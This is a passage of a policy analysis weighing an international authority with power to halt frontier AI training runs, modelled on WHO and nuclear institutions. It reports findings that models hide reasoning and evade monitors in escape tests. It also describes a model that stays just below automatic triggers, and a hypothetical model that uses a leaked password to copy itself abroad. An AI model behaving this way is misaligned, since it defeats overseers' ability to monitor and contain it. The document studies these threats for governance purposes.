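The evidence may also become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which testers would otherwise read for signs of bad intentions. Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures,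 recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

These tests concern models nearly ready for release, but inspectors would probably use similar methods on a half-trained model and have the same trouble. If a treaty required them to prove danger before a halt, a model that hid its abilities well would be the hardest to stop. If it required the developer to prove safety, the difficulty of assessing those abilities would count in favour of a halt. Who bears the burden of proof could therefore matter more for AI than it has for disease.

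### What makes a halt easier to carry out

The IHR have 197 States Parties because an outbreak can start almost anywhere, but far fewer states can host a frontier training run. Barnett thinks an agreement could be built around the United States and China, each bringing in its allies, and Finke assumes a coalition of China and the members of NATO. Leicht's argument partly supports this, because mid-sized powers would be reluctant to oppose the United States and risk losing access to American chips and models. By the same reasoning, a Chinese proposal without strong American support would probably fail.

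A small coalition is easier to assemble, but countries outside it may see it as a club that protects its members' advantage. Hatz notes that critics make the same complaint about the nuclear regime. The coalition may also have to grow. Most AI chips are in the United States, but Barnett warns that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. If AI development spread to many countries, or fewer of them sided with Washington or Beijing, those two governments could no longer represent nearly every country that mattered.

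Data centres are much easier to find than viruses. In 2026 Bundibugyo virus spread in Congo for weeks while laboratories tested for the wrong type of Ebola, whereas Epoch AI can follow the construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre by satellite. Individual chips are harder to trace, because governments that expect a ban could stockpile them and smuggled chips may leave no sales records.

The most encouraging difference is that developers choose to start a training run and can choose to stop it, whereas a government can close every border and still fail to stop a virus. A developer can also save a copy of the run and continue later if the alarm was false, so a mistaken halt is expensive but mostly reversible. For example, if the $35 billion data centre at New Carlisle lasted five years, leaving it completely idle for a month would waste about $580 million. The real loss could be smaller,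 because the operator could use the chips to serve customers during the halt. An AI body could therefore tolerate more false alarms than WHO, whose warnings can deprive poor countries of a season of tourism and trade that they will never recover.

This advantage disappears once training ends, because a dangerous model that had leaked would behave much more like an outbreak.

### The speed of rules and the speed of AI

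METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the best now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

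At that rate, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of

2<sup>t/3.6</sup>

The table applies this formula to the time WHO and its member states spent on four procedures. It is an illustration, because it assumes a constant rate and some of these procedures took place before the period METR measured.

| Procedure | Time taken | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the 2026 Ebola emergency, from the first reports to WHO | 12 days | 8% |
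| Declaring an emergency, median of seven cases | 77 days | 63% |
| Getting the origins team to Wuhan, from the Assembly's request | 8 months | Nearly fivefold |
| Amending the IHR, from first proposals to entry into force | 44 months | About 4,800-fold |

A 4,800-fold increase would turn a one-hour horizon into more than two years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, since the trend could slow down or speed up, and longer software tasks do not necessarily mean greater danger. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the doubling time were 10% longer, the increase over 44 months would still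 be about 2,200-fold. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, and this possible bias, which has not been tested, could change the doubling time.

The table also shows that WHO is slow mainly at making rules. A declaration made within 12 days could interrupt a training run that lasts months, but only if governments had already agreed what should happen next.

The nuclear regime took even longer to develop. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation after the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for AI bodies, includes this slow development among the objections to them. Governments that planned to start with a weak AI body and strengthen it gradually might not have 40 years to do so.

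### A model of the decision to obey

Suppose an international body orders a state to halt a training run. A simple model treats the state as obeying if

D + (1 − c)L ≤ hH + dS

The left side is what the state loses by obeying. D is the loss from the delay, L is the loss if rivals overtake the state, and c is the chance that the rivals also stop. The right side is what the state gains by obeying. H is the harm the model could do, h is how much a halt reduces the probability of that harm, S is the penalty for disobeying, and d is the chance that others detect disobedience.

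These numbers are invented for illustration: D = 10, L = 100, hH = 20 and dS = 20. If the state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rivals will stop (c = 0.5), it expects to lose 60 and gain 40 by obeying, so it refuses. If it thinks the chance is 90% (c = 0.9), it expects to lose only 20 and still gain 40, so it obeys. It switches from refusing to obeying at c = 0.7.

If a Security Council veto reduced S to zero, the benefit would fall to 20 and the state would obey only if c were at least 0.9. A government that faced the penalty but saw no danger in the model would also need c to be at least 0.9. A government that saw no danger and faced no penalty would refuse even if it were certain that its rivals would stop, because its losses from the delay alone would exceed its gains.

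Verification helps in two ways, as better detection does in the model of outbreak reporting. It makes cheating riskier for the state, and it gives the state more confidence that its rivals have stopped. The confidence is worth more in this example, where raising c by 0.1 saves the state 10. If S is 40 and d is 0.5, raising d by 0.1 adds only 4 to the benefit. A state deciding whether to obey might therefore care more about inspections of its rivals than of itself.

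The most serious of the model's several omissions is the temptation to continue training alone. If every rival stopped, a state that secretly continued would gain a lead. If that lead were worth 50, obeying would leave the state 60 worse off than continuing, even if it were certain that its rivals had stopped, so it would refuse. Detection and penalties would then matter much more. How much a government wanted such a lead would depend on whether it thought it could control the AI it was training.

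The model also treats h as fixed, although a halt prevents little harm if rivals build the same AI model anyway. If h rises in proportion to c, the state in the first example switches at c = 0.75 instead of 0.7. The model does not distinguish a government from the companies that lobby it. Finally, S should include damage to a state's reputation, which Finke expects to be the main reason great powers would comply with an AI agreement. Finke adds that a good reputation is most valuable while countries with advanced AI still gain from trade with those without it, which may not last.

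### Applying health-emergency law to AI

Several writers have proposed borrowing WHO's methods, though mostly for purposes other than halting a training run. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby draws on disaster law and cites the IHR as one of several models, along with treaties on nuclear accidents, emergency telecommunications and cybercrime. Truby would define an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and exceeds any one country's capacity to cope. The definition would cover cases where officials only suspect AI is involved, so that they could act before they had proof. Governments would agree on triggers and a severity scale in advance, name a global coordinator within the UN system, and exchange essential information within minutes.

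Truby argues that governments already have the legal tools and do not need a new agency. This argument is reasonable for warnings and coordination, but no existing treaty lets a coordinator stop a training run. The containment measures Truby suggests, such as slowing high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control, apply to systems already in use.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI version of the IHR's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that a state must always report. An incident would go straight to international coordination, without anyone having to show that harm had followed, if a model helped someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if its weights left the developer's control, or if the developer lost control of the model. The paper justifies early escalation by three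 conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the source of the risk and the resulting harm.

The researchers applied all eight of their criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. An autonomous agent that pursued the wrong goals qualified only for an alert, and an alleged plot to make the poison ricin qualified for neither. Because the researchers were testing their own framework on so few cases, the exercise can reveal gaps in its logic but not how well officials would use it.

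Smallpox is on WHO's list because centuries of deaths have shown how dangerous it is. Governments would have to agree on a list for AI with much less evidence, and they could easily disagree about whether severe harm was likely. But they could have that argument before an emergency, when no particular company's model was at stake.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes six phases that a type of AI incident may go through, as an infectious disease does, and matches them with measures ranging from early-warning monitoring to audits and recertification. A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. This approach could suit recurring problems such as fraud with faked voices, where officials can track the number of cases over time. It is less useful when governments want to stop a training run before any incident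 has occurred.

Other researchers doubt how far such borrowing can go. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises WHO's system of notification and emergency response, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". Hatz lists similar objections to nuclear comparisons: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz still defends such comparisons because it is useful to learn why an old policy would fail for AI. The same defence applies to comparisons with WHO, since its failures are at least as useful to study as its successes.

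LawAI's review describes WHO's power to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as a promising but little-explored model for warnings about AI. It also raises the objection that an international response to a dangerous system already in use might be too slow or too hard to coordinate. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme ways to stop an AI that had spread by itself, including shutting down the global internet and using high-altitude explosions to create electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these might fail. Health-emergency law is largely about controlling something already spreading, so an AI body that relied on it for more than early reports and warnings would be preparing mainly for the stage when halting training would come too late.

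## Powers and procedures for an AI incident authority

An authority that waited until a dangerous model had spread would be too late to halt its training. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance who may stop a training run, on what evidence and for how long. WHO's experience helps with most of these choices, often by showing what to avoid.

### Membership

The IHR cover nearly every country because an outbreak can start nearly anywhere. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants equally broad membership for an AI treaty, which every UN member would sign and which would create an agency whose approval is required for large training runs. OpenAI has supported a narrower governance body, led by the United States and including China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

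A body of nearly 200 governments would have more legitimacy than a coalition of states with frontier data centres, but most of its members would have no frontier training run to stop, and the parties to the International Health Regulations took 44 months to change their rules. The coalition could act faster, but other countries would have reason to distrust it, and one of them might build the next large data centre.

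It would make sense for every country to join a warning network, because an escaped model could reach any of them, and for only countries with large data centres to take on a duty to halt training. The UN already has two bodies that could support the network. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue brings governments together, but neither answers emergency calls, so governments would still have to create an office that does.

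### What starts a halt

WHO decides case by case whether an outbreak is an emergency, and has typically taken 77 days from the first official notice. An AI treaty could instead list events that automatically halt training. Chatham House recommends drafting such agreements before a crisis, with "red lines" that describe unacceptable risks, so that governments can adopt them quickly during one.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) compares automatic measures to the circuit-breakers on stock exchanges. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, without anyone first having to show that the fall is a mistake. Gruetzemacher would use circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, for example when many AI agents interact too fast for people to supervise. Against a model that actively undermines human control, he prefers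 a planned series of escalating measures that officials authorise one by one, because an intelligent adversary adapts. A model that had learned the triggers might stay just short of them.

Drafting the list would also be hard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, points out that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks. Automatic consequences can be expensive too, as European governments found in 2009 when WHO's announcement of a mild pandemic activated their vaccine contracts.

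These objections are weaker if the automatic halt is short. Officials could still stop a run that had not set off a trigger, and they would have to decide case by case whether to extend any halt. The triggers should be events that an engineer can observe, such as a model starting a copy of itself outside its test environment. "Dangerous capability" would be a poor trigger because experts could still be disputing whether a model had one when the run finished.

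### How many alarm levels

In January 2020, some of WHO's advisers hesitated over COVID-19 partly because they had no intermediate alert. Gomez and colleagues' AI scheme has one, for incidents that require sharing information but not international coordination. It also lets assessors combine small incidents with the same cause, as EU rules already require financial companies to do. A fault that caused minor trouble at five developers could then count as one serious problem.

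Officials can use a lower level to put off a harder decision, and governments may ignore it. Two levels would probably be enough if each had a fixed consequence. An alert could oblige developers of similar models to look for the same fault, and an emergency could start the halt. A PHEIC has no fixed consequence for other governments, which explains their inaction in February 2020 better than the number of levels does.

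### Who declares, and who can block it

WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency over the affected state's objections, but has sometimes been reluctant to do so. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes giving a similar power to a network of national AI safety institutes, which would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would have technical staff who understood the evidence. But each institute belongs to a government, and its staff might struggle to act against a company that the government wanted to succeed.

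A single official should make the first decision, since a committee cannot meet within an hour. The institutes could then advise on whether to continue.

The United States and China would probably demand a veto like the one each has in the Security Council. A veto would do less harm if it applied only to extending a halt, because the authority could still stop their training runs for a few days at a time while other governments examined the evidence. If they could veto the first halt, they would give up almost no control over those runs.

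### Detection without the developer's government

WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from public sources before China notified it. An AI authority would have fewer such sources. Gomez and colleagues find that, for most types of incident, hardly anyone but the developer can see the danger early, and the developer has the least incentive to report it.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China fully inspect each other's frontier labs, so that each knows what research the other is doing. According to the article, China would have a strong incentive to agree if the race were sufficiently unstable and the United States slowed its own developers first and offered a reciprocal audit. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on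 frontier development.

Staff numbers would not be the main obstacle. Sweden's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility. That would be far too few for a training run that lasts months, but keeping four resident inspectors at each of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database would take only 344 people.

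Secrecy is a much bigger problem, because an auditor who understood a rival's training run well enough to judge its danger could also learn how to copy it. Foreign inspectors could instead watch only power use and network traffic, and leave the model to auditors from the developer's own country. The inspectors could then tell that a run was continuing, but the authority would depend on the developer's staff to learn that it had gone wrong.

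### Protection for early reports

South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly and lost its air links within days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect individuals who report violations, and would treat retaliation against them or their families as a breach in itself. Companies also need some protection. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that under the EU's code of practice, a developer that reports a serious incident is not admitting wrongdoing.

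That principle does not remove the commercial penalty. A developer that reports an incident and stops its run would lose ground to competitors whose models have the same fault. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body pause a whole class of training runs, which could keep competitors from overtaking the developer that reported. But a developer that was behind might report a doubtful incident to slow the leaders down.

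Protection should therefore cover the act of reporting, and perhaps the company's competitive position, but not carelessness that the report reveals. A company that had ignored earlier warnings could still face a penalty. The authority would also need to punish developers that knowingly file false reports.

### National regulators

WHO relies on national officials to quarantine travellers or close a border, and an AI authority would need a national regulator to make its halt orders enforceable under domestic law. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how such a regulator could work. Developers would report incidents to a government agency on a phone line open day and night, and the agency would coordinate containment if necessary. US nuclear plants already have to report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity.

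A regulator may be too weak, or too close to the company, to use its power. The Institute for Security and Technology raises the first concern about a US proposal to require testing before a model's release. The government's testers could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, so an understaffed agency would hardly constrain anyone.

For a halt, the default should be the opposite. Domestic law would require the developer to stop after a trigger event unless the regulator gave written reasons for letting the run continue. Governments would need to pass this law before joining, since the 2024 IHR amendments showed how long parliaments can take. They should also rehearse a halt, because a regulator trying to stop a data centre for the first time during an emergency would probably make mistakes.

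### Time limits, review and appeal

The polio emergency, which WHO declared in 2014 and still had not ended in 2026, is a good argument for strict time limits. So is the cost of a halt, since idle chips at the New Carlisle data centre would waste about $19 million a day. If a halt costs C and might prevent harm H, it is worth its cost when the probability that it prevents the harm is at least C/H. The table takes H to be $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophe in California's law.

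| Length of halt | Cost of idle chips | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $58 million | 6% |
| 14 days | $268 million | 27% |
| 30 days | $575 million | 58% |

The figures leave out what the developer loses to competitors, and a model that escaped permanently could do far more than $1 billion of harm. But they show why a three-day halt can rest on much weaker evidence than a month-long one. An authority could order an initial halt of three days, extend it by two weeks if a panel of experts agreed, and require a vote of member governments for anything longer.

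Expiry dates give a state a reason to stall until the halt runs out. To prevent this, the countdown could pause whenever inspectors lacked access. A developer should be able to appeal, but the halt should continue in the meantime, since a court might otherwise suspend it long enough for the training run to finish. If the alarm proved false, members could share the developer's losses. That would make governments more willing to accept the procedure and officials less afraid to use it.

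### What other states receive

In 2007 Indonesia withheld its flu virus samples because it expected no vaccines in return. Countries without frontier AI could similarly refuse to cooperate by hosting data centres for developers who want to avoid the rules or letting smuggled chips through their ports.

In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a US-led forum that would reward countries and companies with access to AI if they took part and followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes backing an international AI agency with a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips, built on existing export controls. Countries that stayed outside the regime would presumably struggle to buy chips.

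Poorer countries have good reason to doubt such offers after the scramble for COVID-19 vaccines. Access that depends on good behaviour can also become a means of pressure in unrelated disputes. A treaty would be more convincing if it fixed a share of computing power in advance. It should also give every country the same incident warnings and security fixes as coalition members, at the same time. Warnings are easy to provide, and they would matter most to countries that could not investigate an escaped model themselves.

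### Leaving

The United States left WHO after a year's notice. Finke recommends a notice period of four months for an AI agreement, which is shorter than about seven in ten of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. A short period makes joining easier, because a government can leave quickly if it reassesses the risks. But it also lets a state leave in the middle of an investigation, as North Korea tried to do in 1993.

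Finke describes a possible solution in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. If a withdrawing party is involved in an armed conflict when its notice period expires, it remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI treaty could likewise keep a state bound while a halt order against it is in force. However, no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty, so nobody knows whether a great power would accept or obey such a clause.

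### One incident under two designs

Suppose a developer in state A is 40 days into a 58-day training run on 100,000 H100 chips. Its engineers discover that the model, while being trained on programming tasks, has used a leaked password to start a copy of itself on rented computers abroad. They do not know whether there are other copies.

The table shows how this invented incident would unfold under two designs, assuming at first that A follows the rules. The WHO-style authority has the IHR's deadlines, and its head can only recommend a pause. The table assumes that the developer takes a day to inform its government and that the Emergency Committee takes two days to meet. The coalition's treaty requires an immediate halt after certain events, including this one.

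| Time after discovery | WHO-style authority | Coalition with an automatic halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Developer investigates | Developer stops the run and phones A's regulator and the authority |
| 2 hours | Developer investigates | Regulator confirms the halt under A's law and has the site's outside connections cut |
| 6 hours | Developer investigates | All members receive a warning and begin looking for copies |
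| 24 hours | Developer informs A's government | Foreign inspectors confirm that the chips have stopped training |
| 72 hours | A's officials finish their assessment | Experts extend the halt by 14 days |
| 96 hours | A notifies the authority | Search for copies continues |
| 120 hours | A answers the authority's questions | Search continues |
| 168 hours | A and the authority fail to agree on whether this is an emergency | Search continues |
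| 216 hours | The authority's head hears the committee, declares an emergency and recommends a pause | Experts begin to consider whether training can resume safely |

If the developer kept training until the WHO-style authority recommended a pause, it would train for another nine days, using about 7.7×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is nearly eight times the compute at which the EU's rules for the largest models begin to apply. Under the coalition's treaty, it would train for another hour, using about 3.6×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A careful developer would stop at once under either design, so the difference matters mainly when the developer wants to continue.

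The WHO-style authority would be faster if A agreed that there was an emergency. The authority's head could then declare one at about 120 hours, without waiting for the committee. Even so, the country with the rented computers would receive no official notice for the first four days, and the copy could spread further in that time.

#### If A refuses under the WHO-style design

A could make the procedure fail at almost every step. Its officials could delay notifying the authority by prolonging their assessment. They could also refuse to answer questions, and the authority could then publish only what it had learned from other sources, as WHO did about Tanzania.

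If the authority declared an emergency anyway, A could ignore its advice, and the run would finish nine days later. If the authority's rules set conditions like those in Article 43, A could claim that its own safeguards made ignoring the advice lawful.

#### If A refuses under the coalition design

The coalition would be nearly as helpless if the developer and A's government both kept quiet. Power meters and network monitors can detect training, but A had declared this run, so they would show nothing unusual. The coalition would need a whistleblower, or a cloud company that noticed the copy.

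Suppose instead that the developer reported the incident but A's government ordered it to keep training. Foreign inspectors would see within a day that the chips were still training. If A expelled them, the expulsion could count as a breach of the treaty. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can similarly presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation.

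Other members would then know that A was in breach, but they could not stop the training run. Sanctions take months to have much effect, and an embargo on new chips would not affect the 100,000 already installed. The run would need less than 18 more days, and only a remote switch or an attack could stop it in that time. A would probably never have agreed to the switch, and an attack could start a war.

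The main advantage of the coalition's treaty is with a government that is undecided. Under the WHO-style design, officials in A who favoured a pause would have to win an argument against the developer and its allies while the run continued. Under the treaty, opponents of a pause would have to persuade A's leaders to order a company to break A's own law, and those leaders would know that rivals would find out and might restart their own training. Some governments would still give that order, but fewer than would ignore a WHO-style recommendation.

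#### The copy abroad

Stopping the training run would not remove any existing copy of the system. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If officials end containment too early, they face the original threat again, and a system that resists control might leave dormant copies on many devices. A halt order should therefore stay in force until investigators have traced the copies they can find, and the experts should not treat two weeks without activity as proof that none remain.

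### Whether to create the power

#### The case that only a binding authority is enough

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the most demanding version of the argument. It argues that preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping AI research and development for decades, because nobody knows at what point AI becomes too dangerous to control. Scher and colleagues add that a halt must come before developers have trained a dangerous system. After that, governments would have to control how people ran the system as well as how they trained its successors, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

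Some developers accept part of this. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that Altman called for an international body whose work would include "slowing frontier development when needed". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. They have an interest in saying so, since it excuses them for continuing. But the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which suggests they are right.

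The argument that competition will usually defeat voluntary restraint is persuasive, but it is a weaker case for an incident authority. If the danger threshold is unknown, the first visible sign of trouble may come too late for a body that waits for incidents. Such a body would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who want AI research to stop for decades. That would demand far more of governments than the emergency powers that states have refused to give WHO.

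#### The case for an alert and information body

Ngaire Woods, a political economist at Oxford, wrote *Living Without an AI Kill Switch* (2026) after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Woods wants governments to coordinate, share information rapidly and compel developers to meet basic safety standards. National governments would enforce these standards, so an international body would not need the power to halt AI training.

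A Hoover Institution paper by Koonin helps explain why this may be the limit of what is possible. Koonin accepts that governments can regulate the use of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine, but treats regulating frontier development as a separate and much harder problem.

WHO's 2003 SARS alerts were not binding, but they helped hospitals in other countries contain imported cases. A prompt warning about a newly discovered software weakness could be just as useful, because companies could repair their systems without being ordered to. In the hypothetical incident, a warning would help other countries find the copy.

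The same body could do nothing about the run if A wanted to finish it. Governments might also create an alert system and consider the problem solved, much as California kept the reporting duties and dropped the shutdown requirement. That risk is a reason to keep arguing for stronger powers, but hardly a reason to reject the alert system, since any later power to halt training would need the same phone lines, definitions and trained staff.

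#### The case that a power to halt is itself dangerous

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and makes society more fragile. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents. If they are right that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies, drastic measures against superintelligence would do considerable harm for little benefit.

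A government could also misuse a halt deliberately, by inventing an incident to stop a foreign competitor or by threatening to halt a domestic company that refused a military contract. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* warns that the power to switch off a model could become a political or commercial weapon if too few people held it, but could become useless if it were shared among too many. It cites the Pentagon's attempt in 2026 to blacklist Anthropic, which shows that a government will use its legal tools against an AI company.

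Scher and colleagues reply that a company with a superintelligence would concentrate power even more, but this will convince only people who expect superintelligence soon. Limiting the authority's powers answers the objection better. A would-be dictator would gain little by capturing an official who could stop a run for three days, had to publish reasons and never had access to the weights. A permanent council of two governments that approved every large training run would be a much more tempting target. However, a state determined to finish its run could exploit each of these limits to gain time.

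Exemptions could be as dangerous as the power to halt training. The EU AI Act excludes models developed solely for military purposes, and the United States and China would probably ask for a similar exclusion in a treaty. The authority could then stop companies from training models while the two governments continued military training runs that no outsider could inspect.
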